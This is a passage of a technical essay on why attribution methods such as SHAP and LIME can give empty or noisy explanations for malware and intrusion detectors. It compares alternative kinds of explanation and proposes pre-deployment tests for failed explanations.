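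The same difficulty would arise for graph neural networks, which take a graph of connected items as input, such as computers and the traffic between them. In *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues evaluate explanations of intrusion detectors of this kind with structural attacks, which alter the graph itself. A class-change test on a graph could delete the connections that an explanation ranks highest. But if a detector flags any computer that contacts at least 20 others, and one computer contacts 100, the detector will still flag it after two connections are deleted. An explanation that gives each of the 100 connections equal credit would be correct but fail the test.

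### Empty explanations that pass

The test can also make the opposite error and approve an empty explanation, which is more awkward for a measure of completeness. For example, when the two-indicator detector f(x) = x₁x₂ classifies a benign app with neither indicator, SHAP with an all-zero background returns a row of zeros. The test still needs a top feature, and a program that sorts tied values may keep them in their original order, in which case the test starts with x₁. No value of x₁ changes the class, so the test sets x₁ to |0 − 1| = 1 and moves on to x₂. When x₂ reaches 1, the detector flags the app, and the test records a valid explanation even though SHAP ranked nothing.

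This depends on the two indicators coming first in the data, but it could happen in any detector whose first few features are influential. A test for empty explanations has to use the values as well as the order.

The rule in step 4 is also flawed. If a feature's original value is 0.5, the rule sets it to |0.5 − 1| = 0.5, which undoes the test's change before the test moves on to the second feature. For values near the middle of the range, the test therefore barely alters the two features together. Some explanations may fail for this reason even when changing both features would have switched the class.

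Judging a score also requires knowing how well randomly chosen features would do. Suppose that 10 of the 29 features in RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 could each change a sample's class alone. Two features picked at random would then include at least one of them 58% of the time, which would make a score of 84% less impressive. On NSL-KDD, if only one of the 41 features could change the class, a random pair would include it about 5% of the time. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both scored 3% on denial-of-service attacks. Either hardly any of those samples had a feature that could change the class, or the two rankings were no better than chance. A random control could help distinguish these explanations, but the published tables don't include one.

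## Is an empty explanation ever correct?

If the question is which features in a file affected the verdict, an empty explanation is correct when deleting the file's features would have made no difference. It is much less useful to an analyst who wants to know why the detector classified the file as benign rather than malicious, because the reason may be something the file lacks. Other kinds of explanation can include missing features, but each also fails on some inputs.

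To compare them, suppose a detector reads five features of an Android app: whether it declares a touchscreen, belongs to the launcher category, requests internet permission, requests permission to send text messages (SMS), and requests permission to read the phone's state. It flags an app only if the app requests both the SMS and phone-state permissions, which Warnecke and colleagues found highly relevant to malware verdicts. Our app has the first three features but not the other two, so the detector calls it benign.

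| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Answer for this app |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution by deletion | Which present features does the verdict depend on? | None: (0, 0, 0) |
| Pertinent negatives | What is the least one could add to change the verdict? | The SMS and phone-state permissions |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change of any kind that changes the verdict? | Add both permissions |
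| Anchor | Which rule makes the verdict at least 95% likely? | An empty rule, or "no SMS permission", depending on the sampling |
| Sufficient reason | Which values guarantee the verdict, whatever the others are? | "No SMS permission" or "no phone-state permission" |

### The case for zeros

The detector classifies the app as benign under all eight ways of keeping or deleting its three features. The exact Shapley value of each feature is therefore zero, and neither more perturbations nor a better regression would change that. A method that gave the touchscreen a positive value would be incorrect for this detector.

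These zeros may not be degenerate under the definition in Warnecke's thesis, which requires an ill-posed optimisation problem. A linear regression with an intercept, fitted to all eight perturbations, has exactly one best solution, and its coefficients are zero.

This defence doesn't cover every all-zero explanation, because a feature can affect the score without changing the label. For example, SHAP gave only zeros for the benign Drebin+ app, even though Gradients showed that the network's score responded to three of the app's features.

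### Which alternatives count?

The analyst objects that the zeros are not specific to this app. Five binary features allow 32 apps. The detector classifies 24 of them as benign, and a deletion method that explains labels returns zeros for all 24. As with the two-indicator detector earlier, these include apps that are only one permission away from being flagged.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove a general result that supports this objection in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. They call a class monotone if deleting parts of an input never moves it out of the class, as "benign" is here. For inputs in a monotone class, every explanation, even one that selects no features, passes a test that only deletes features, so passing is no evidence that an explanation is good.

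They also show that present features can't fully explain some verdicts. They call an explanation sufficient if every input that contains the selected part gets the same label. The word "great" is not a sufficient explanation for a positive review, because "not great" contains it too. Similarly, if we add both missing permissions to our app, the detector flags it, although all three original features are still there. So even the full list of the app's features (touchscreen, launcher and internet) doesn't guarantee a benign verdict, and it would be a poor answer to the analyst's question even if a method returned it.

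Malicious verdicts are easier to explain. The detector flags any app with both suspicious permissions, whatever else the app contains, so those two permissions are a sufficient explanation.

Weinbauer and colleagues searched ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text for inputs that are contained in another input with a different label, and found some in nine of the datasets. In MUTAG, 25 of the 183 molecules were such inputs. None of the datasets included malware, so it is unknown how common such inputs are among apps.

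The two sides agree on how the detector behaves but disagree about which other apps the explanation should compare this one with. If the comparison is with versions that have fewer features, zeros are correct. If it is with an app that also has both suspicious permissions, the same Shapley calculation gives each missing permission −0.5 and the three present features zero. Anyone who uses an all-zero baseline has chosen the first comparison, even if unintentionally. The second seems more useful to an analyst deciding whether to trust a benign verdict, since the danger is that the app is malware.

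### Pertinent negatives

Doctors routinely use absent symptoms in a diagnosis. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu. They call such absences pertinent negatives, and look for them by solving

min over δ of c · max{s_t(x + δ) − s_other(x + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

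where δ may only add features to the input x, s_t is the score of the original class, and s_other is the highest score of any other class. The first term is large as long as the original class wins, and κ sets how clearly it has to lose. The last two terms keep the addition small. An optional further term, computed with an autoencoder, keeps the altered input realistic.

The method also looks for pertinent positives, the smallest set of features present in the input that would produce the same verdict on their own. For our app, that set is empty because the classifier already labels an app with no features as benign. The pertinent positives therefore give the same result as SHAP, and only the pertinent negatives give the analyst new information.

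One of the experiments closely resembles the benign app example. The team trained a network to sort a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not in a country with high corruption risk. An expert agreed that such a location would have raised the risk, because the invoice amount was already high. Across 45 invoices, experts accepted the pertinent negatives 94.7% of the time.

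Dhurandhar and colleagues write that one can "almost always" find pertinent positives and negatives, and in all three of their datasets, adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time. This may be less true of malware detectors. For an app that our detector flags, no pertinent negative exists, since adding features can never change the verdict to benign. Deletion has the reverse problem, since it explains malicious verdicts but not benign ones.

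The search can also miss a pertinent negative that exists, because it starts at δ = 0 and follows the gradient. If the detector is the small ReLU network from earlier, which stays at zero until both indicators are present, the gradient at the start is zero and the search never moves. When a search fails to change the class, the team's procedure multiplies c by 10 and tries again, but this doesn't help here because c multiplies a gradient that is still zero.

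An input can also have too many pertinent negatives. If a detector flags an app for any one of 100 indicators, an app with none of them has 100 pertinent negatives of one feature each. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect long lists to overwhelm users, and think pertinent negatives are most useful when the classes are close to each other.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual may delete features as well as add them, so it can also explain why the detector flags an app. For example, the app would have been benign without the SMS permission. For our benign app, the smallest counterfactual is the pertinent negative. *Efficient Computation of Contrastive Explanations* (2020) makes this connection in general and uses it to find pertinent negatives with existing counterfactual methods.

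A counterfactual exists for every input unless the detector gives all inputs the same label, but a search may not find it. Changing any one of our app's five features leaves the verdict benign, and of the ten possible pairs, only one changes it. A search that tries only single changes would wrongly report that nothing can change the verdict. Trying every pair is easy with five features, but Drebin+ has 545,333 features and therefore about 149 billion pairs. "No counterfactual found" usually reflects the limits of the search, and it establishes a fact about the detector only if the search covered every possible change.

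### Anchors

An anchor is a rule under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require a precision of at least 0.95, so at least 95% of the perturbations that satisfy the rule must get the original label. Among the rules that qualify, their algorithm looks for the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all perturbations that satisfy it. The algorithm builds rules by adding conditions to an empty one. Because a rule's true precision is unknown, it keeps sampling perturbations until a rule meets the threshold with enough confidence.

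For our app, the result depends on where the perturbations come from. If they only delete features, every perturbed app is benign and the empty rule has a precision of 100%. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the features outside the rule from other rows of the dataset. If half of those rows are apps with both suspicious permissions, the empty rule has a precision of 50%, while the rules "no SMS permission" and "no phone-state permission" each have a precision of 100%. The algorithm should pick whichever of these two rules applies to more apps.

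With realistic data, the method can again select the empty rule. In the full Drebin dataset, 95.7% of apps are benign. If the detector labels every app correctly and the perturbations are drawn from that dataset, the empty rule has a precision of 95.7% for every benign app, just enough to meet the precision threshold. It also has the highest possible coverage, so no other rule would be preferred. The analyst would get the same empty explanation for every benign app, and it would mostly reflect how rare malware is in the dataset.

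The documentation for *Anchors* in Alibi, Seldon's open-source library, describes an empty anchor as a sign that no particular subset of features is necessary for the prediction, and notes that this can be typical of very imbalanced data. Seldon's FAQ calls it expected behaviour. An empty anchor is at least easier to interpret than a row of zeros, because it has a precision and a coverage. A precision of 1 means something quite different from a precision of 0.957. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with perfect precision are informative about any kind of model, whereas less precise ones may tell the user nothing if the model could be arbitrarily complex.

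Anchors can also be too long. A rule that fixes every feature of the input always qualifies, so every input has an anchor, but that rule may apply to almost nothing else. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model made a prediction about a person's income with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor needed nine of the person's 12 attributes, and the user could learn little from it except that the case was close to the decision boundary.

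### Sufficient reasons

Formal methods replace the 95% with certainty. A set of features S is sufficient for the verdict on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on all features in S

and a sufficient reason is such a set from which one can't remove anything. The literature has several other names for it, including abductive explanation and PI-explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents these explanations as answers to the question of why the classifier made its prediction.

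Our app has two sufficient reasons, each with one feature: the missing SMS permission and the missing phone-state permission. Either absence is enough to keep the verdict benign. The pertinent negative includes both because changing the verdict requires adding both permissions.

A sufficient reason always exists if each input is a fixed row of ones and zeros. The whole row determines the classifier's output, and one can drop features until removing any other would leave the output undetermined. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) credits Darwiche and Hirth with the proof for Boolean classifiers. Explanations here can cite zeros as well as ones, so this result is consistent with the finding that present features alone may be insufficient.

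By this definition, a sufficient reason S can be empty exactly when the detector gives every input the same label, because every input agrees with x on an empty set. Our app's detector gives different labels to different inputs, so an all-zero explanation is wrong by this standard.

The drawback of sufficient reasons is that they can be long. For the detector that flags an app with any one of 100 indicators, the only sufficient reason for a benign result lists the absence of all 100. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges the general criticism that such reasons can become too large to understand. It shortens them by taking into account that some combinations of features can't occur.

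These explanations are also hard to compute. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), finding one for an arbitrary logical formula takes a number of calls to an NP solver (a program for hard search problems) that grows in proportion to the number of variables. Finding the shortest one is even harder. For a detector the size of Drebin+, the computation is more likely to run out of time than to return an empty explanation.

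### A rule for empty answers

An empty explanation is correct if the output is the same for every alternative the question covers. If any alternative changes the output, the zeros omit something that affects it. Before applying this rule, one has to decide whether the alternatives include additions to the input and whether the output is the label or the score.

Zero relevance values may be misleading even when they are computed exactly. Suppose a detector flags an app only if it has exactly one of two features. An app with both is classified as benign, and its Shapley values with an all-zero baseline are (0, 0), yet deleting either feature would get it flagged. Each feature's positive and negative effects cancel out, so checking an empty explanation requires examining the detector's outputs as well as the relevance values.

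With three present features, eight queries cover every deletion. An average Drebin+ app has 48 present features, too many to check this way. If deleting features can never raise the malware score, as in a ReLU network without negative weights, querying the app and the empty app is enough. Every other deletion scores between these two, so if their scores are equal, no deletion changes the score. For other detectors, random deletions can only give an upper limit on how often a deletion changes the output. If 500 independent draws all leave the output unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of possible draws would change it. The explanation should then be marked "no effect found in 500 draws" instead of "no effect".

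For our app, the eight queries confirm that the zeros are correct for deletions. A ninth query, with both missing permissions added, returns "malicious", so the analyst should also be told that the benign verdict depends on the absence of those permissions.

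## What does incompleteness mean for security work?

Incomplete explanations are a nuisance for analysts who check alarms, but a serious problem for those who review files a detector has cleared. Warnecke and colleagues advise security teams to use perturbation-based methods only where other means can compensate for incomplete explanations. They don't name those means, so the advice has to be tested against each kind of work.

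### Checking alarms

Analysts in a security operations centre usually review alarms and either dismiss them or pass them on for investigation. At the Drebin+ rates, about 29 of every 1,000 flagged apps lack enough opposite-class perturbations. This estimate uses the rate for malicious apps, although at the detector's reported precision about 74 of every 1,000 flagged apps are harmless. Those false alarms probably have enough such perturbations about as often as real malware, because the detector must have flagged them for something they contain, and deleting it should make the detector classify them as harmless.

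*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts per centre per day, and analysts ignore 62% of them. If all of these alerts came from a detector with the Drebin+ rate, about 111 a day would lack a usable explanation, and analysts would look at about 42 of those.

For these alerts, an empty explanation mostly wastes time. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, one of whom said, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." Investigators use logs, earlier incidents and lists of known malicious addresses, none of which depend on an attribution method. First-line analysts also seem to use feature scores less than researchers might hope. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in these centres and interviewed 24. Participants rarely mentioned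 using detailed feature graphs on live alerts, and preferred a short summary with known warning signs and a next step. Triage therefore meets the condition that Warnecke and colleagues set.

Incomplete explanations may also erode analysts' trust over time. In the interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, too little explanation led to scepticism, a moderate amount raised confidence, and too much technical detail caused confusion. The team derived this pattern from rough averages of coded interview statements, and it describes how much detail people want, not how they react to an explanation that is all zeros. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns that analysts who gradually lose trust in a model may overlook attacks it has correctly detected.

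Explanations fitted to noise are more dangerous than empty ones. A participant in the study by Mink and colleagues worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Rastogi and colleagues found that people accepted less accurate predictions if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. But seeming relevant is a poor test of an explanation. A malware expert interviewed by Bhusal and colleagues would use only methods that ranked the average position of a PDF's images as the top feature. Two of the eight methods did, and the expert would have discarded the other six without evidence of what the detector relied on.

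*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a user study of AI assistants for analysts, found that the style of an explanation affects trust, accuracy and workload. It recommends aiming for appropriate rather than maximum trust. By that standard, it is better for a tool to display "no explanation found" than to list ten features chosen by chance.

Some proposals use attributions to decide which alerts an analyst sees first. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) suggests ranking alerts by their "SHAP impact". If that means the highest single value, an alert with an empty explanation goes to the bottom. Correct values can also produce a bad ranking. The app with two indicators from earlier gets 0.5 for each, while the app with ten redundant indicators gets 0.1 for each, so the app with more evidence against it ranks lower. Ranking by the detector's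 score avoids both problems.

### Reviewing benign verdicts

About 690 of every 1,000 benign Drebin+ apps lack enough opposite-class perturbations according to the pass rate in the paper's main text, or 758 according to the rate in its table. The problem is worse for DAMD and much milder for VulDeePecker's code snippets.

Developers review cleared files to find what their detector misses, and investigators review them after a breach. Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, say that explanations can help investigators understand why an alert was or wasn't triggered. Their model sorts alerts at a university's security centre into important and irrelevant. This is alert screening, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation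 in Security Operations Centers*, define as filtering, prioritising, correlating and adding context to alerts. Filtering out an alert as irrelevant is in effect a benign verdict, and an analyst may never see that alert.

The most important files to find in a review are malware that the detector missed. These files are probably among those that black-box methods explain badly, because the methods receive the detector's verdicts rather than the true labels, and the detector called these files benign. This is an inference rather than a measured result.

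The quality of the explanation should depend on why the detector missed the file. If harmless-looking features outweighed suspicious ones, deleting the harmless-looking ones can turn the verdict malicious, and the explanation may reveal the problem. If the detector has no feature for the malicious behaviour, or gives it no weight, it will classify every perturbed version of the file as benign. A white-box method wouldn't expose the malware in that case either, because it can only show what the detector relied on, and the malicious behaviour played no part in the verdict.

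The published rates cannot settle whether this inference holds without a separate count for missed malware. They seem to contradict it, because Drebin+ has a recall of 92.4% and so misses 76 of every 1,000 malicious apps, yet only 29 of every 1,000 fail the perturbation test. At face value, at least 47 of the 76 missed apps must have passed. But Warnecke and colleagues count perturbations in the class opposite to the input's, and they do not make clear whether a missed malicious app counts as malicious or benign. If it counts as malicious and all of its perturbations are classified as benign, its opposite-class share is 100% and it passes, even though LIME would receive only one label. The recall also comes from test data, while the perturbation count may include apps that the network was trained on.

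A reviewer can't treat an empty explanation as a warning sign either. With the class mix of the full Drebin dataset, about 3 of every 1,000 cleared apps are malware. Even if all three had empty explanations, so would roughly 700 harmless apps. Explanations of cleared code look more promising. With VulDeePecker's reported precision and recall, about 70 of every 1,000 cleared snippets are vulnerable, and far fewer explanations should fail.

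Reviewers may also find zeros reassuring. When LIME gave zero weight to some events in a log, Bhusal and colleagues took this to mean that those events were irrelevant to the prediction. If a file is classified as benign and no feature appears to have affected the verdict, a reviewer could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the file contains nothing suspicious.

So reviewing benign verdicts doesn't meet the condition for perturbation-based methods, at least for Android apps. An expert could read the app's code or run it in an isolated environment, but a team that has to do this for seven out of ten apps might as well do it from the start.

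### Auditors and customers of remote services

Warnecke and colleagues recommend that someone who can only query a detector use LIME, which performed best among the black-box methods, or train a substitute model that imitates the detector and run a white-box method on it. Recommending LIME seems to conflict with their advice to avoid perturbation-based methods when nothing else can fill the gaps, because an outside auditor often has the fewest other ways to fill them. The two recommendations are compatible if the auditor mainly examines malicious verdicts, but an auditor who wants to know why the detector clears certain files will often get no explanation from LIME.

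The number of queries can also be a problem, since explaining 1,000 files with 500 perturbations each takes 500,000 queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes how language model providers can recognise attempts to copy a model, because many queries that are plausible individually form a suspicious pattern together. An honest audit or attempt to train a substitute could look much the same. If the provider then limits the auditor to 100 perturbations per file, an input with an opposite-class share of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no opposite-class label, compared with 8% for 500 perturbations.

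This is harder with detectors built on language models that are available only through an interface. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) notes that some closed models, including Gemini and Claude at the time, didn't return the probabilities of their outputs, and estimates them by repeating the query and counting the answers. The same approach could turn verdicts into scores for an attribution method. In the earlier example of an app with one of two indicators, deleting that indicator lowered the malware score from 0.119 to 0.002. That difference would be visible in 100 repeated queries, with about 12 malicious verdicts before the deletion and usually none after. But repeating 500 perturbations 100 times each takes 50,000 queries for one app. If the method uses logarithms of probabilities, a count of zero also gives minus infinity, which can leave the app without an explanation.

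Many such detectors generate written explanations instead of using attribution. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes one that reads an Android app's permissions, code calls and web addresses and summarises the high-risk ones in a fixed format. Its developers tested it on 11,189 benign and 12,128 malicious apps. Its explanations will rarely be empty, because the format requires risky items whatever the verdict. But listing a permission doesn't show that it led to the verdict. To test that, an auditor would still have to remove the listed permissions and query the model again.

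Other systems use a language model to put attributions into words. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) trains language models to write explanations based on the SHAP values of a separate malware detector. If the SHAP values are zero or fitted to noise, the language model may still write a fluent explanation, and an analyst who reads only the text couldn't tell that the attribution had failed.

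A provider could instead run a white-box method itself and send the explanation with each verdict. This would suit a customer who trusts the provider, although a participant in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted to be able to redact explanations because they might reveal a company's intellectual property. It would help an independent auditor less, because the explanation would come from the organisation under audit.

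### Automated responses

Some software acts on explanations without a person reading them first. xNIDS, for example, uses them to create rules that block an attack. If an explanation is empty, the software cannot build a rule from it, and the attack can continue even though the detector raised an alarm. If all the values are equal, or reflect noise, the software may block harmless traffic.

*MalGuard* (2025), which detects malicious packages in the main repository for Python software, depends on its explanation method in a similar way. It takes the features that LIME ranks highest and looks them up in a table of code calls and their possible malicious purposes, and the matches become the written explanation. If LIME fails, MalGuard has no meaningful features to look up. But MalGuard only explains packages flagged as malicious, and automated blocking also starts with an alarm, so both mostly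 deal with inputs that black-box methods explain better.

That doesn't make perturbation-based methods safe for automated blocking, because nobody compensates for the remaining failures. To meet the condition, the software has to detect a failed explanation and either send the case to a person or use a default response. Zeros are easy to detect, but detecting noise takes repeated runs or other checks.

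Practitioners want explanations they can act on, but they also see risks in them. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but warned that such specific advice is riskier than a general explanation. Another said that many centres already have approved procedures, which automated advice might contradict. Those procedures could be the default when an explanation fails.

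### Would an attacker exploit the gap?

Warnecke and colleagues made completeness a security criterion partly because an adversary might submit inputs that an explanation method can't handle. If attackers can do this deliberately, the low failure rate for malicious apps is little reassurance. That rate was measured on the Drebin dataset, which was published in 2014, two years before LIME, so the people who wrote its malware had no reason to think about LIME explanations.

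It isn't clear how much an attacker would gain from an empty explanation. An attacker usually wants first to get a file classified as benign, and a file that achieves this will probably have an empty explanation anyway. If the detector flags the file, an empty explanation doesn't cancel the alarm, and an analyst will normally investigate. The attacker might gain some time or keep an automated rule from triggering. A convincing but misleading explanation would probably be more useful, because people readily accept plausible explanations.

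We also lack evidence that attackers do this. Warnecke and colleagues didn't test the argument, and the published attacks on explanation methods that they review are mostly designed to produce a false explanation, not an empty one. The attacks they discuss on white-box methods require access to the model's parameters and were designed for images, where tiny changes go unnoticed. A binary feature can't change slightly, and altering code carelessly may break the program. They conclude that explanation methods are vulnerable in principle, but that the practical threat is hard to assess.

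One of these attacks matters more for audits than for malware. It lets whoever controls a model's answers, which in an audit is the provider, hide what the model relies on from people who use LIME or SHAP. An auditor with only query access could receive a full and plausible explanation that is false.

The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed seldom raised attacks on the detectors themselves. Only four of the 18 named robustness to attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool, and most cared more about whether the tool classified correctly.

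## How can gaps be found and reduced before deployment?

A security team can find most gaps before deployment by running the explanation method on a few thousand files and counting the failures separately for flagged and cleared files. Better settings for a black-box method remove some of these failures, and switching to a method that uses the network's weights usually removes more. Some files will still have no useful explanation, and the software should report this to the analyst.

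### A test procedure

1. Sort the test files by the detector's verdict, not their true label, because the explanation method only receives the verdict. Draw a random sample of flagged files and another of cleared ones. Add the known false alarms and the missed malware as two further groups, plus a list of corner cases, such as very short programs, apps with hardly any features, and files that score close to the threshold.
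2. Explain every file with the settings the team will use after deployment, and count the missing, constant and empty vectors.
3. For black-box methods, record the opposite-class share and how well the local surrogate fits the model's outputs. For Integrated Gradients, check that the values add up to the difference in output.
4. Run each black-box explanation at least three times with different random seeds, and record how many of the ten highest-ranked features recur.
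5. Report each group separately, since an average over all files mostly reflects how many of them are benign.

For step 2, the definition in Warnecke's thesis is easy to program, but it needs an adjustment for sparse data. Suppose KernelSHAP gives 0.01 to each of the 100 features in a Drebin+ app and zero to the 545,233 that the app lacks. The whole vector isn't constant, but it doesn't rank the app's 100 features against each other. The program should therefore compare only the features that the method could perturb.

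The usual measure of fit in step 3 is R², which is 1 minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the variation in the model's outputs. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If every perturbation gets the same output and the surrogate fits exactly, the division is 0/0. The Python library scikit-learn reports R² as 1 by default in that case, so an empty explanation can get a perfect score. The test should record such cases as failures.

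The overlap in step 4 is meaningful only relative to chance. Warnecke and colleagues found that, on Drebin+, an average of 4.8 of LIME's ten highest-ranked features recurred between runs, compared with 4.2 for LEMNA and 2.6 for SHAP. An average app has 48 features, and two random lists of ten of them would share about two. If SHAP's lists contained only features that the app has, they were barely more repeatable than random ones.

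Perfect overlap can be misleading too. A program that breaks ties by position will return the same top ten for an all-zero vector every time, and so will a method that always starts from the same random seed. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, standard LIME had perfect overlap in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A version that samples differently and also repairs the perturbed traffic records averaged only 0.575 on the same six. Because the experiment changed the sampling and the repair together, it can't show which lowered the overlap, but it does show that repeatability under one sampling rule needn't carry over to another.

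The whole test is quick for some methods and impractical for others. Explaining 3,000 files three times each, with 500 perturbations per explanation, takes 4.5 million queries. At the speeds that Warnecke and colleagues measured on Drebin+, LIME would take about five minutes to fit the regressions and SHAP about 23 hours, not counting the time to create and classify the perturbations. LEMNA needs about 690 seconds per app on DAMD, so a single pass through that dataset's 2,123 apps would take about 17 days.

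### What a clean result proves

Suppose the test finds no failures in 3,000 randomly drawn files. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A service that checks a million files a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures daily.

The bound applies only to the group that the team sampled. Establishing it for both verdicts would take 3,000 flagged files and 3,000 cleared ones, and with 300 files the bound loosens to 1%. Missed malware is even scarcer. A quarter of the Drebin dataset contains about 1,390 malicious apps, and at the reported recall Drebin+ misses about 100 of them. Even if all 100 had usable explanations, the failure rate for missed malware could be as high as 3%.

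A random sample with no failures also gives no assurance about inputs that an attacker chooses, so the corner cases belong in a separate list. They can't be used to estimate the failure rate because they weren't drawn at random, but a single failure among them shows that the method is incomplete.

### Scores and extra perturbations

If the detector provides scores, the regression can use them instead of the labels without extra queries. Scores can show effects that don't change the label, as in the earlier example of the app with one of two indicators, but they can't help when nothing in the file affects the score. No one seems to have measured how many empty explanations this removes on a real detector.

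Using more perturbations helps when the share that receives the opposite class label is small but not zero. If that share is 0.1%, a method needs about 3,000 perturbations for a 95% chance of at least one opposite label, and about 10,000 to expect ten. The larger number is 20 times what Warnecke and colleagues used for LIME. A different sampling rule may achieve the same result without more perturbations, as it did for the app with ten redundant indicators.

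Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed a way to estimate how many perturbations an input needs. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, give each relevance value a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. By "true value" they mean the one the same method would give with unlimited perturbations. After S initial perturbations, the number still needed for 95% intervals is

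G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/1.96)²] − S

where s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error so far, π̄ is the average weight of the perturbations, and W sets how wide an interval is acceptable. (Slack and colleagues call W the width, but in this formula it is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end.)

For the two-indicator detector and an app with both indicators, a surrogate with an intercept has a mean squared error of 1/16. With equal weights of 1 and W = 0.1, the formula gives a total of 96 perturbations. Halving W quadruples the total to 384.

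The number of perturbations needed varies a lot between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues estimated that 200 to 5,000 were needed at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed number such as 500 is therefore more than some inputs need and far too low for others.

They also checked whether the intervals were well calibrated, by computing 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counting how often these contained the value obtained from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, they did so 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP. These rates are good, but the datasets were images, each divided into 20 regions, and two tables about criminal defendants and loan applicants. None had thousands of features or labels that rarely switch.

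These intervals can't detect an empty explanation. If the model outputs 0 for every perturbation, s² is 0 and each interval shrinks to almost nothing around zero. The formula then gives G = −S, meaning that no more perturbations are needed. The same can happen when the opposite class is rare. If its share is 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that the first 200 perturbations all get the same label, and the method would stop there with very narrow intervals. A program should rely on the intervals only after the perturbations have produced both labels, or at least some variation in the scores.

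Slack and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by choosing perturbations where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On images of French bulldogs, the explanation's quality stabilised within a couple of hundred queries, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling. But this uncertainty is proportional to s², so when all outputs so far are 0, every candidate looks equally certain and the method chooses at random.

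### Other replacement values

When no deletion changes the output, a black-box method can only fill in different values. Drawing each feature's replacement from its distribution in real data isn't enough for binary features. QII did this and still produced many zeros. A background of flagged files works better because it switches suspicious features on.

As with the malicious values that Wei and colleagues swapped in, the explanation now covers how the file differs from the malware in the background, so another malware family would give a different explanation. The tool should show the analyst which background it used. The number of queries also rises, because KernelSHAP averages the output over all background rows for each mask. For a PDF document in Mimicus+, 100 background files would increase the default 2,318 queries to 231,800.

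In network traffic data, setting a packet length or duration to zero may produce impossible records. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested LIME with perturbations from five statistical distributions, including skewed ones that may suit traffic data better than the symmetrical Gaussian. They also replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree or a random forest. They explained four classifiers trained on CIC-IDS-2018, a large intrusion dataset reduced to 32 features, and ran every configuration 30 times with 5,000 perturbations.

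The linear surrogate sometimes fitted very badly, with an R² of 0.047 for one classifier under Gaussian sampling. Decision-tree surrogates reached an R² of almost 1 for all four classifiers under three of the distributions, including the Gaussian. The skewed distributions mostly gave more repeatable top-ten lists.

This looks like a large improvement, but a deep enough decision tree can memorise its training data, so a near-perfect R² is convincing only on perturbations the tree has not seen. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene don't describe such a check or give opposite-class shares. A tree's importance values also normally lack a sign, so an analyst can't tell whether a feature counted for or against an alarm. Most importantly, the experiment covers only three traffic records, one each from the most common, second most common and rarest classes. The results make the settings worth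 trying, but three records are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

The protocol-aware study shows that changing the perturbations can reverse the assessment of a method. LIME's average faithfulness score for deep neural networks was 0.28 with standard settings and −0.07 with protocol-aware settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. SHAP's score barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. A team that adopts new perturbations should therefore repeat the whole test, not just the part that failed.

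Making explanations more stable can also make them less complete. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe GLIME, a version of LIME that samples close to the input and gives nearly identical results on every run. But perturbations close to the input switch the label less often, as they did for the app with both indicators. DLIME, which they also describe, removes the randomness by sampling from clusters of training data. This guarantees repeatable explanations, but they can still be based on too few switched labels.

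### Weights or a substitute model

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP to anyone with access to the model's weights. Both did well on accuracy and are fast enough for routine use. On Drebin+, LRP took about 8 milliseconds per app and Integrated Gradients about 110, compared with 9 seconds for SHAP. A developer should still count the empty vectors, use the score before the sigmoid, and try a second baseline for benign files.

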